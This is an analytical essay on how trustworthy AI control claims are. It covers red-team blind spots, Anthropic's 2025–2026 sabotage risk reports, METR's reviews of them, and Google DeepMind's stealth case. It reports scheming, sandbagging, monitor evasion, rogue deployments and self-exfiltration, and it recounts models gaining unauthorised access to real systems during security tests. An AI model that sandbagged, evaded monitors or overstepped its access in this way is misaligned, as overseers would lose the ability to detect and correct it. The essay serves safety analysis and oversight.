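Even a perfectly run test supports a claim of safety only through an argument, and the argument might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when experts calculate a risk, they give the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is:

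P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The earlier calculation for untested strategies uses the same formula, with A meaning that the red team tried every kind of strategy that matters.

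The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and papers can be wrong without being retracted. They also discuss a safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, which put the chance of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. The study's argument had around 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the study calculated.

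The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. Correcting for this gave an even lower estimate of the risk, so the conclusion had been right, although people had trusted it for five years on partly bad reasoning.

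The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model of the reactions left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the underlying physics, but rechecking their arithmetic wouldn't have revealed the missing reaction. Similarly, a red team that leaves out a strategy can't discover the omission by counting its results more carefully.

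Small doubts about an argument matter mostly when the calculated risk is tiny. If a developer claims a risk of 1%, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed can add at most 0.1 percentage points. A one-in-ten chance that the red team missed something important can easily add more than 1 point. For most control claims, obscure logical errors are less of a concern than ordinary doubts about whether the test was good enough.

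Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Physicists did this when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. They argued that such holes would quickly decay. In case that was wrong, they also argued that cosmic rays would already have created similar holes inside dense stars and destroyed those stars, which still exist. Similarly, a second argument for a control claim shouldn't rely on the same red team as the first.

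Faster testing doesn't remove these doubts. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so attention had to shift to whether the test equipment was trustworthy and correctly judged which results were failures. An automated red team could similarly run millions of attacks and produce an extremely small 3/n figure. But if the program that scores the attacks can't recognise a certain kind of successful attack, it will record every attack of that kind as unsuccessful.

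Littlewood and Strigini also described a dispute among engineers about whether to give such figures at all. Some engineers they respected thought a numerical probability for design faults was a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". The two still preferred numbers because they let people see how uncertain a claim is, but said that if they rewrote the paper they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone could be in the number.

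### A red team weaker than the schemer

In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Jan Leike suggests that safeguards and the red team testing them could share a blind spot. A monitor trained on examples labelled by people may do little to catch strategies that people would miss. The red team is also human, so it may not think of those strategies, or may fail to get the model to pursue them well. The safeguards would then pass the test, even though a model that was really scheming could get past them if it found such a strategy.

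Leike concedes that this kind of ability may be easier to measure than many others, because an attacker either gets past the safeguards or doesn't, so testers can score the result objectively. The red team also doesn't have to get the model to use its full ability if it can estimate that ability accurately. But he thinks developers' methods for making such estimates aren't good enough yet.

A commenter on the essay suggested giving the model more advantages in the test than it would have in practice, such as private space to reason, perfect knowledge of the safeguards and help from human attackers. Someone replied that this might improve the attacker in some ways and not others, and that nobody could be sure the red-teaming had gone far enough unless the attacker was at least as good as a fully capable schemer in every way.

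Bridge engineers can allow for uncertainty by designing for twice the expected load, since the extra strength covers many errors in their estimates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works when engineers can identify what stresses a system and when its behaviour changes smoothly as the stress increases. Software usually meets neither condition, because a particular combination of events can make it fail under a light load. Giving the red team extra advantages is like testing a bridge with extra weight. It provides a margin against stronger versions of a known attack, but a new strategy may put a different kind of stress on the system.

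Redwood Research makes the best case for relying on such a margin. Besides the generous assumptions described above, Redwood assumes in its tests that a schemer can choose exactly how often to attack, even if the best rate is once in 10,000 opportunities. In one study, finding the best rate took so much computation that Redwood called it "basically absurd" to think the AI could do it in its head. An early schemer would probably be worse at this planning than the test attacker.

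Redwood doesn't assume that a model has unlimited skill at carrying out a plan. In its original control experiment, the attacking system sometimes hid flaws in code so well that they got past every safeguard. Redwood measured how often this happened and used the rate as a cautious estimate of the risk. This makes sense for a model that sometimes succeeds but can't do so at will. It becomes less reassuring as models grow more skilful.

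For the safeguards it expects to use, Redwood believes that a very intelligent person who knows mathematics and game theory can often find a nearly optimal strategy in less than an hour, so a red team with weeks to search should find it too. This is a judgement based on experience with the problem, not an experimental result. Redwood also says that defeating control might require only a few insights. That would make it easier for a red team to find all of them, but missing even one could be decisive.

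Whether generous assumptions make up for a missing strategy depends on what they change. The table continues the earlier example, in which an untested kind of strategy would succeed half the time.

| What the developer does | Miss rate for tested strategies | Chance that the model uses an untested kind | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the original 300 clean attempts | 1% | 10% | 5.9% |
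| Also learns that the test attacker was so strong that real attacks of these kinds would never succeed | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Uses the advantages to search much more widely for new strategies | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |

Widening the search for strategies can bring the total below 5% because it makes a missed strategy less likely, whereas making the attacker unrealistically good at known strategies can't. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) suggests letting the red team learn from failed attacks and use weaker but trusted AI systems to help. Both could lead it to new strategies. Perfect knowledge of the safeguards may also help, if the team uses it to look for gaps as well as to perfect attacks it already has.

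Generous assumptions can also help when the real model is unlikely to find the missing strategy. If the strategy takes a lot of trial and error to discover, an early schemer may never find it, because it risks getting caught at its first failure. This protection disappears if the developer has seriously underestimated the model, since a more capable model could work out the strategy in advance. For the same reason, Ord and colleagues say that conservative estimates are "not enough" when the theory or model they are based on might be wrong.

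Another participant in the discussion of Leike's essay agreed that control was difficult to evaluate but thought alignment was harder to evaluate. This is plausible, since a scheming model can behave just as well in a test as an aligned one. It's a fair reason for a developer to put more effort into control, or to trust a control result more than an alignment result, but it doesn't make the control result accurate. A developer that claims a 1% miss rate still has to show that its red team searched a wide enough range of strategies.

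Redwood became less enthusiastic about conservative tests, mainly because it doubted that AI companies would use them to make clear safety cases. It thought that only about half of control research should rely on conservative assumptions. It also thought that if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, there was a more than 50% chance that no leading company would follow a plan with clear evidence that it would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year.

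## Control claims in published risk reports, and what reviewers found

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its deployed models, as practice for requirements its own rules might later impose. Bowman and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic called the comparable risk "low", which is one step higher. Its models had become much more capable in those ten months. The pilot's argument relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, while the August report relied partly on safeguards that would stop them.

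### From weak models to working safeguards

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review of the pilot the same day. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three general claims in Anthropic's argument. The first is that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second is that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. The third is that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The first two are inability claims, and the third concerns alignment. Anthropic also examined nine ways in which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or escaping to outside computers, and estimated how strongly various factors reduced each danger.

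Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered all the company's models, including those used only internally. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". But this model could do a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. Anthropic was also using it heavily for coding and data generation, sometimes with no human operator. The pilot's argument from weakness therefore gave less reassurance than before. Anthropic now relied more on an assessment of the model's alignment, on evidence that the model couldn't undermine that assessment, and on the model's limited ability to reason without writing the reasoning down.

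In the same report, Anthropic said it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and humans reviewed whatever they did. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them. So Anthropic expected that its claims that models lacked the ability would eventually stop holding, and that the conclusion would then rest on alignment and control.

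It was also unusually specific about how bad the sabotage might be. It gave priority to cases in which a model's actions would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. This makes a very low probability of sabotage easier to interpret, because the harm is itself an increase in the probability of catastrophe.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It also believed that its alignment assessment would probably have detected a model with consistent misaligned goals. Redwood Research questioned how reliable the assessment was, but didn't think this mattered much yet, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If that is right,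 Anthropic's conclusion could be correct even though the assessment, one of its main supports, was weak. This weakness would become dangerous once a later model was capable enough that the conclusion depended on the assessment.

### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as they were on July 15. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company didn't plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be the more powerful of the two.

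Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it has already observed from misalignment it doesn't know about. It calls unknown misalignment "pervasive" if the model would act on it across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if only particular situations would bring it out. Covert capabilities are abilities that let a model deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In simplified form, the eight claims are:

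| | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Alignment |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Alignment |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Alignment and inability |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is "likely" to be mitigated | Control |
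| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated | Control |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen | Completeness |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds in is low | Tampering |

Claims 5 and 6 are the control claims. Claim 6 covers the scheming model that control researchers worry about most, one with hidden goals that it pursues everywhere. Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards against this kind of model and relies more on claim 3, that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

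Claim 5 has several parts, because Anthropic has more chances to intervene in some harms than in others. For most reversible harms from internal use, the argument is that a misaligned model would make many harmful attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors its models. The company would notice at least one and could then limit the damage.

Repeated attempts make this argument much stronger than it might seem from a monitor's score. If a monitor catches only one attempt in five, a model that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of being caught at least once. But if the monitor can't recognise the kind of attack the model is using, it will miss all 20.

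If a model causes irreversible harm, such as by copying itself to outside computers, catching its next attempt will be too late. With the same monitor, the model would have an 80% chance of succeeding the first time unless something else stopped it. Anthropic therefore argues separately that such harm from internal use is likely to be mitigated. For customers' use, it thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to arise but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

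Diffuse sandbagging, in which a model puts slightly too little effort into thousands of safety research tasks, is another difficult case. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from this is also likely to be mitigated, but the four-step argument doesn't apply, since no single attempt would stand out for a monitor to catch.

### How much the conclusion depends on the safeguards

Anthropic's structure lets a reader estimate the danger from each kind of misalignment by multiplying three quantities:

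risk = P(the misalignment exists) × P(it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it) × P(the safeguards fail)

Anthropic states its claims in words such as "likely", so any calculation needs invented numbers. Suppose that known misalignment certainly exists and has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year without safeguards. Suppose also that context-dependent misalignment has a 10% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while pervasive misalignment has a 2% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 50% chance of causing one. The total risk without safeguards is then about 2% a year.

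If "likely" means 80% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the safeguards fail 20% of the time for known and context-dependent misalignment, and 40% of the time for pervasive misalignment. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows change one or both of the main assumptions.

| Assumptions | Known | Context-dependent | Pervasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
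| Safeguards fail more often (50% and 80%) | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Pervasive misalignment is more likely (10%) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4% | 4.5% |

In this example, the safeguards greatly reduce the risk, from 2% to 0.6%, but two thirds of what remains comes from pervasive misalignment, the case in which Anthropic trusts its safeguards least. Two people could agree with both of Anthropic's claims and still disagree about the remaining risk by a factor of more than two, because they interpret the wording differently. The total is 0.4% if "likely" means 90% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, but 0.9% if they mean 60% and 50%.

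The last row is important because a single mistake could cause both problems. Anthropic counts its failure to find severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models as evidence that the new ones don't have it. But this is good evidence only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment, which is claim 1. The safeguards also depend partly on claim 1, since they have to detect what a model is doing. If claim 1 is false, hidden misalignment is more likely than Anthropic thinks and its safeguards are less likely to stop it. In the example, the total risk is then 7.5 times the original figure.

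METR had complained that the pilot didn't make clear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. The August report makes this clearer, because a reader can change one claim and see how that affects the rest. But the reader has to supply the numbers, and optimistic numbers will produce a reassuring answer.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August and, as Axios reported, cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says an outside partner had built the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access,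 but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

These incidents are poor evidence of scheming, since a model that believes it is attacking a simulation may not be pursuing a hidden goal. They are better evidence that Anthropic didn't fully know what its models were doing or which systems they could reach. This matters to claim 5, because a company can't limit harm it hasn't noticed. Anthropic also became less confident in one of its arguments for claim 3 after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their bad behaviour was easy to see, and it had taken this as a sign that natural misalignment would be easy to see too.

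Anthropic allowed that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change reflected caution about uncertain evidence rather than a measured increase in risk. Anthropic also uses the labels rather loosely. In June, the document released with Mythos 5 said that the company's overall assessment of alignment risk "remains" low, although the company had called the risk very low in April.

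The August report lists four ways the assessment of misalignment might be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as the company trains larger models. They may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Nearly all of these would make the models more dangerous, so a reader should take the rating as Anthropic's best guess, with more room for the true risk to be higher than lower.

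### What METR found when it checked the arguments

For METR's review of the pilot, Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees and sent written questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to its checklist of basic assumptions, so outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement of them.

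METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simpler misaligned reasoning might still go unseen, because the model could act on a bad "instinct" without writing it in the text a monitor reads, much as a person can favour a friend without consciously deciding to. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4 and didn't think it led to significant risk, because the model was too limited to do much with such instincts. The same gap would be more serious in a stronger model.

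Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities. Anthropic argued that a scheming model would have little reason to sandbag, because a model that seems less capable gets less access and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR thought a patient model might do it anyway while waiting for a better opportunity, either to avoid alarming researchers or to mislead them about how quickly AI was improving. Anthropic used the model's poor performance as evidence of safety, so it needed to know whether that performance was genuine. METR also wanted more detail about the training meant to make sandbagging difficult, because training on short tasks might do little to stop a model from sandbagging on long ones.

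An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the pilot. The final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues before publication, which improved the report but means that the published criticisms understate the problems in the draft report. The longer list is better evidence of how reliable a company's unreviewed reasoning is.

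METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 as it stood on February 11, then reviewed a revised version it received on March 3. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. This is more informative than publishing only the final review, because readers can see what changed.

METR's harshest judgement concerned the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February Risk Report, where Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR agreed with the conclusion itself once it took account of later evidence. The case shows that a company can publish a firm risk rating without enough evidence for it, though nobody was harmed as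 a result. It doesn't show that Anthropic's control claims were equally weak, because the section was mainly about what the models could do.

### How much an outside review can prove

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the August report's misalignment section, which contains the control claims. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, wrote in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

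Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't easily discover that a fact in it is wrong. If Anthropic wrote that its monitors covered a certain kind of work and they didn't, the reviewers would probably have no way of knowing. The review also appeared on October 20, more than three months after the date the report describes, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

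Anthropic could redact any part of that review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any of their conclusions during the company's checks. This is reassuring about the published review, but even an unused veto can matter, because reviewers may soften a criticism to avoid a dispute. And when no review appears, the public can't tell whether nobody wrote one or the company blocked it. METR expected different terms for its later work with the company.

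METR got far more access for its next review, which again concerned automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. More importantly, it finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which means a warning might already have been due.

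Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that the company redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". The public could check most of the reasoning in the lightweight review, which had little inside information, but had to take more of the thorough one on trust, so a review without redactions is not necessarily better.

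Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. A model can find errors that tired humans miss, and any specific error it points out is easy to check. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because a scheming model would have strong reason to approve an argument that it was safe.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The METR reviews described so far responded to arguments that Anthropic had already written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR made its own assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The one-month pilot focused on rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their company's knowledge or permission. METR said the companies had redacted no information that was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

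METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one very hard to detect or shut down. This is less comforting than a rating of "very low", but the two are compatible because a small rogue deployment that staff soon discover is far from a catastrophe. The companies' safety depended partly on the agents being unable to sustain a rogue deployment. This is an inability claim, so it will need checking again as the agents improve.

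METR (2026) says in its June progress report that a researcher who spent weeks testing monitors inside Anthropic found weaknesses, but concluded that current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

METR's assessment left out more indirect ways of undermining human control, such as quietly doing bad safety research. These include the dangers Anthropic lists first, and they are the ones a monitor is least likely to notice. METR's findings therefore support Anthropic's conclusions about escape and unauthorised use of its computers much more than its conclusions about sabotaged research. Because the two organisations' reports address different questions, they do not independently confirm a single "low" rating.

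### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind took a different approach in 2025, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues presented the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They designed five tests of stealth (the ability to reason about oversight and get around it) and eleven of situational awareness (a model's ability to reason about itself and its circumstances). They argued that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming in real use. They found no concerning level of either ability in the leading models of the time.

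This is an inability claim, but it contains a smaller control claim. A model that is bad at stealth could still try something harmful, but clumsily. To conclude that the attempt would fail, the developer has to assume that ordinary oversight, such as colleagues checking each other's work, would catch it.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and published their assessment in April 2026. They objected that Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm". The definition matters because a model that can't bring about a global catastrophe might still be able to delete a company's records or cause an expensive power cut. If the term covers only global catastrophe, the case may be sound but doesn't address these smaller harms. To cover them too, the tests would have to rule out much less sophisticated plans. Without a definition, some readers may accept the case as a narrow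 claim while others rely on it as a broad one.

The reviewers also found it unclear how the case was connected to any deployment decision. This makes it hard to judge whether the evidence was good enough, since letting staff try a model on harmless tasks requires less evidence than giving it control of important systems. It also makes it hard to tell whether the case affected how Google deployed the model.

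The reviewers' criticism of the premise about ordinary oversight is the most damaging, because the rest of the argument depends on that premise. They thought Google DeepMind had given little support for it, and cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed millions of computers worldwide, disrupting airlines and hospitals. In August 2012 a mistake in new trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone in either case, but the companies' ordinary checks missed the errors, and the damage happened before people could stop it.

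A model might therefore cause severe harm with very little stealth, if its harmful action looked like a routine change and took effect quickly. The accidents don't show how often this would happen. Companies make huge numbers of software changes without disaster, and a clumsy model that attempted sabotage at random would usually fail or get caught. But Phuong and colleagues claimed near certainty, so even rare gaps in oversight matter.

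Suppose a model that fails every stealth test makes one harmful attempt, and ordinary oversight catches 95% of such attempts before they do damage. The chance of harm is then 5%, and few people would call that almost impossible. To support its conclusion, the developer would need evidence that oversight catches far more than 95% of attempts, or that such a model would hardly ever make one. The stealth tests can't provide evidence about oversight because they measure the model, not the people overseeing it.

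Google DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have been right. The model was much weaker than those of 2026, and a harmful plan needs both a gap in oversight and a model capable of carrying it out. But the case was overconfident, because it used good evidence of the model's limited abilities to support a much stronger claim about what would happen in a real company.

### Overconfidence and candour in the same documents

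Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed real-time filters among the protections against people using its most capable models to make biological or chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Every control claim depends on the safeguards running, and here the company was wrong about that for eleven months. The lapse doesn't show how well Anthropic's monitors would catch a scheming model, because these filters guard against human misuse.

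In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a security test. Anthropic didn't find out until August, so it didn't know about the incident when it rated the model's sabotage risk as very low in February. It missed the incident again when it searched about 141,000 records that summer, and discovered it only after assembling more records to give to METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

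The incident might not have changed the February rating, since the model believed it was in a simulation. But it is direct evidence against assuming that the company would notice harmful behaviour quickly. The usual argument for claim 5, that a misaligned model would make many attempts and get caught at least once, is much weaker if the first catch comes seven months later. The larger search is some evidence on the other side, because it makes it less likely that many more such incidents occurred.

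Anthropic's February report was therefore overconfident about its safeguards, and METR found that it was also overconfident about automated research. However, the public knows about the missing filters and the January incident because Anthropic disclosed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming information it didn't have to. He thought better of Anthropic after reading the August report, provided that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

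That condition is hard to check from outside, but the August report looks better calibrated than its predecessors. Anthropic made its weakest control claim about the most dangerous kind of model, raised its rating after bad news and listed reasons why it might still be wrong. Its broad conclusion that the risk was low also survived METR's reviews. The overconfidence was mostly in the steps leading to that conclusion, especially in Anthropic's assumptions about its monitoring and its knowledge of its own systems. These mistakes did limited harm while the models were too weak to exploit them.

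Disclosing doubts helps only if the people who make decisions see them. Anthropic used the ratings in its February report to conclude that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A manager who reads only the "low" rating in a summary table misses an important caveat, that the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop the worst kind of model.

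## How control claims enter developers' deployment rules

A risk rating affects a company's deployment decisions only through the rules the company follows in making them. Those rules can treat a control claim as a necessary condition, a sufficient condition, or one reason among several. For example, a bank might refuse any large transfer that lacks a second signature, but may still refuse a transfer that has one for another reason. The second signature is then necessary. If the bank pays out whenever there are two signatures, the second one is sufficient. If a manager weighs the signature along with the clerk's record and the customer's history, it is one reason among several.

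The harm from a mistaken control claim depends on how the developer uses the claim. Suppose a developer has two arguments that a model is safe, an inability claim and a control claim, and each is wrong for one in ten dangerous models. If the mistakes are independent, the developer will deploy 1% of dangerous models when it requires both arguments and 19% when it accepts either one. Both figures move closer to 10% the more the arguments share a weakness. When the control claim is one reason among several, outsiders can't make this calculation, because only the people deciding know how much weight they gave it.

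A control claim can license deployment even when the rule makes it only a necessary condition. Once a model has met every other requirement, accepting the claim clears it for release. It therefore matters who judges the claim, as well as how the rule describes it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the written frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has since changed its rule, and OpenAI has announced that it will rewrite its own.

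### Anthropic's strong argument

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the next threshold. It also allowed Anthropic to deploy a model above that threshold if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need further ones. These safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from misusing or stealing the model, so the rule didn't depend on a control claim about scheming. But it shows how putting safeguards in place can allow a developer to deploy a more capable model.

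The old policy had a separate rule for misaligned models, which applied only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic then had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it wrote in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write sabotage reports for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

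Version 3 followed two weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It applies to systems that the developer relies on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit such sabotage.

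At first, this argument may rely heavily on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine limits on access, code review, monitoring of internal use, tests showing that the models can't commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive people. By this wording, a control claim is one reason among several, and the policy sets no minimum for it, such as a maximum miss rate. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore try to compensate with evidence of good alignment.

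The recommendation is stricter for models that could automate AI research. Developers of these models should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This would apply to a control evaluation in which AI systems played the red team, ran the monitor and wrote up the results.

Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation on sabotage but says it can't guarantee this. It plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether each report's assessment is adequate and, based on it, what to deploy or develop. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The two of them can therefore approve a deployment despite a weak control claim if they think the benefits are large enough.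 If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report.

Anthropic's timetable also means that a control claim can be published after the model has been deployed. Such a claim can't have been a public condition of deployment, though staff may have made the argument privately beforehand. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each model. If it concludes that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next full report then reviews whether the decision to deploy was reasonable.

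Anthropic's rule for changes in its safeguards is similar. The company promises either to keep to the practices described in a risk report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. It also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. So if a monitor stops working, as Anthropic's filters for contractors did, the policy calls for disclosure but doesn't automatically halt use of the model.

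### What version 3 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

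Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that have probably helped to accelerate AI progress dramatically. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily wait.

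Anthropic therefore still requires a strong argument while it is clearly ahead, but not once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The same model with the same safeguards could be forbidden one month and allowed the next because a rival had caught up. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but this is a much weaker commitment than a requirement to pause.

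Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "there is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here." He objected that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one, and that a company can always convince itself if a release is important enough. He also worried that Anthropic would no longer maintain the practical ability to pause. He is largely right about the policy's wording. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve deployment decisions, but outside the two situations above, no published standard obliges the officer to refuse. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers, which gives some protection against self-deception. However, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and the policy does not require a deployment to wait for their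 comments.

The change has mixed implications for the licensing effect. A company that deploys to keep up with its rivals isn't relying on a control claim to justify deployment, but admitting that its safeguards are inadequate is also less likely to stop it.

### OpenAI's condition and the missing rewrite

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more categorical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to deploy the model. This rule became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

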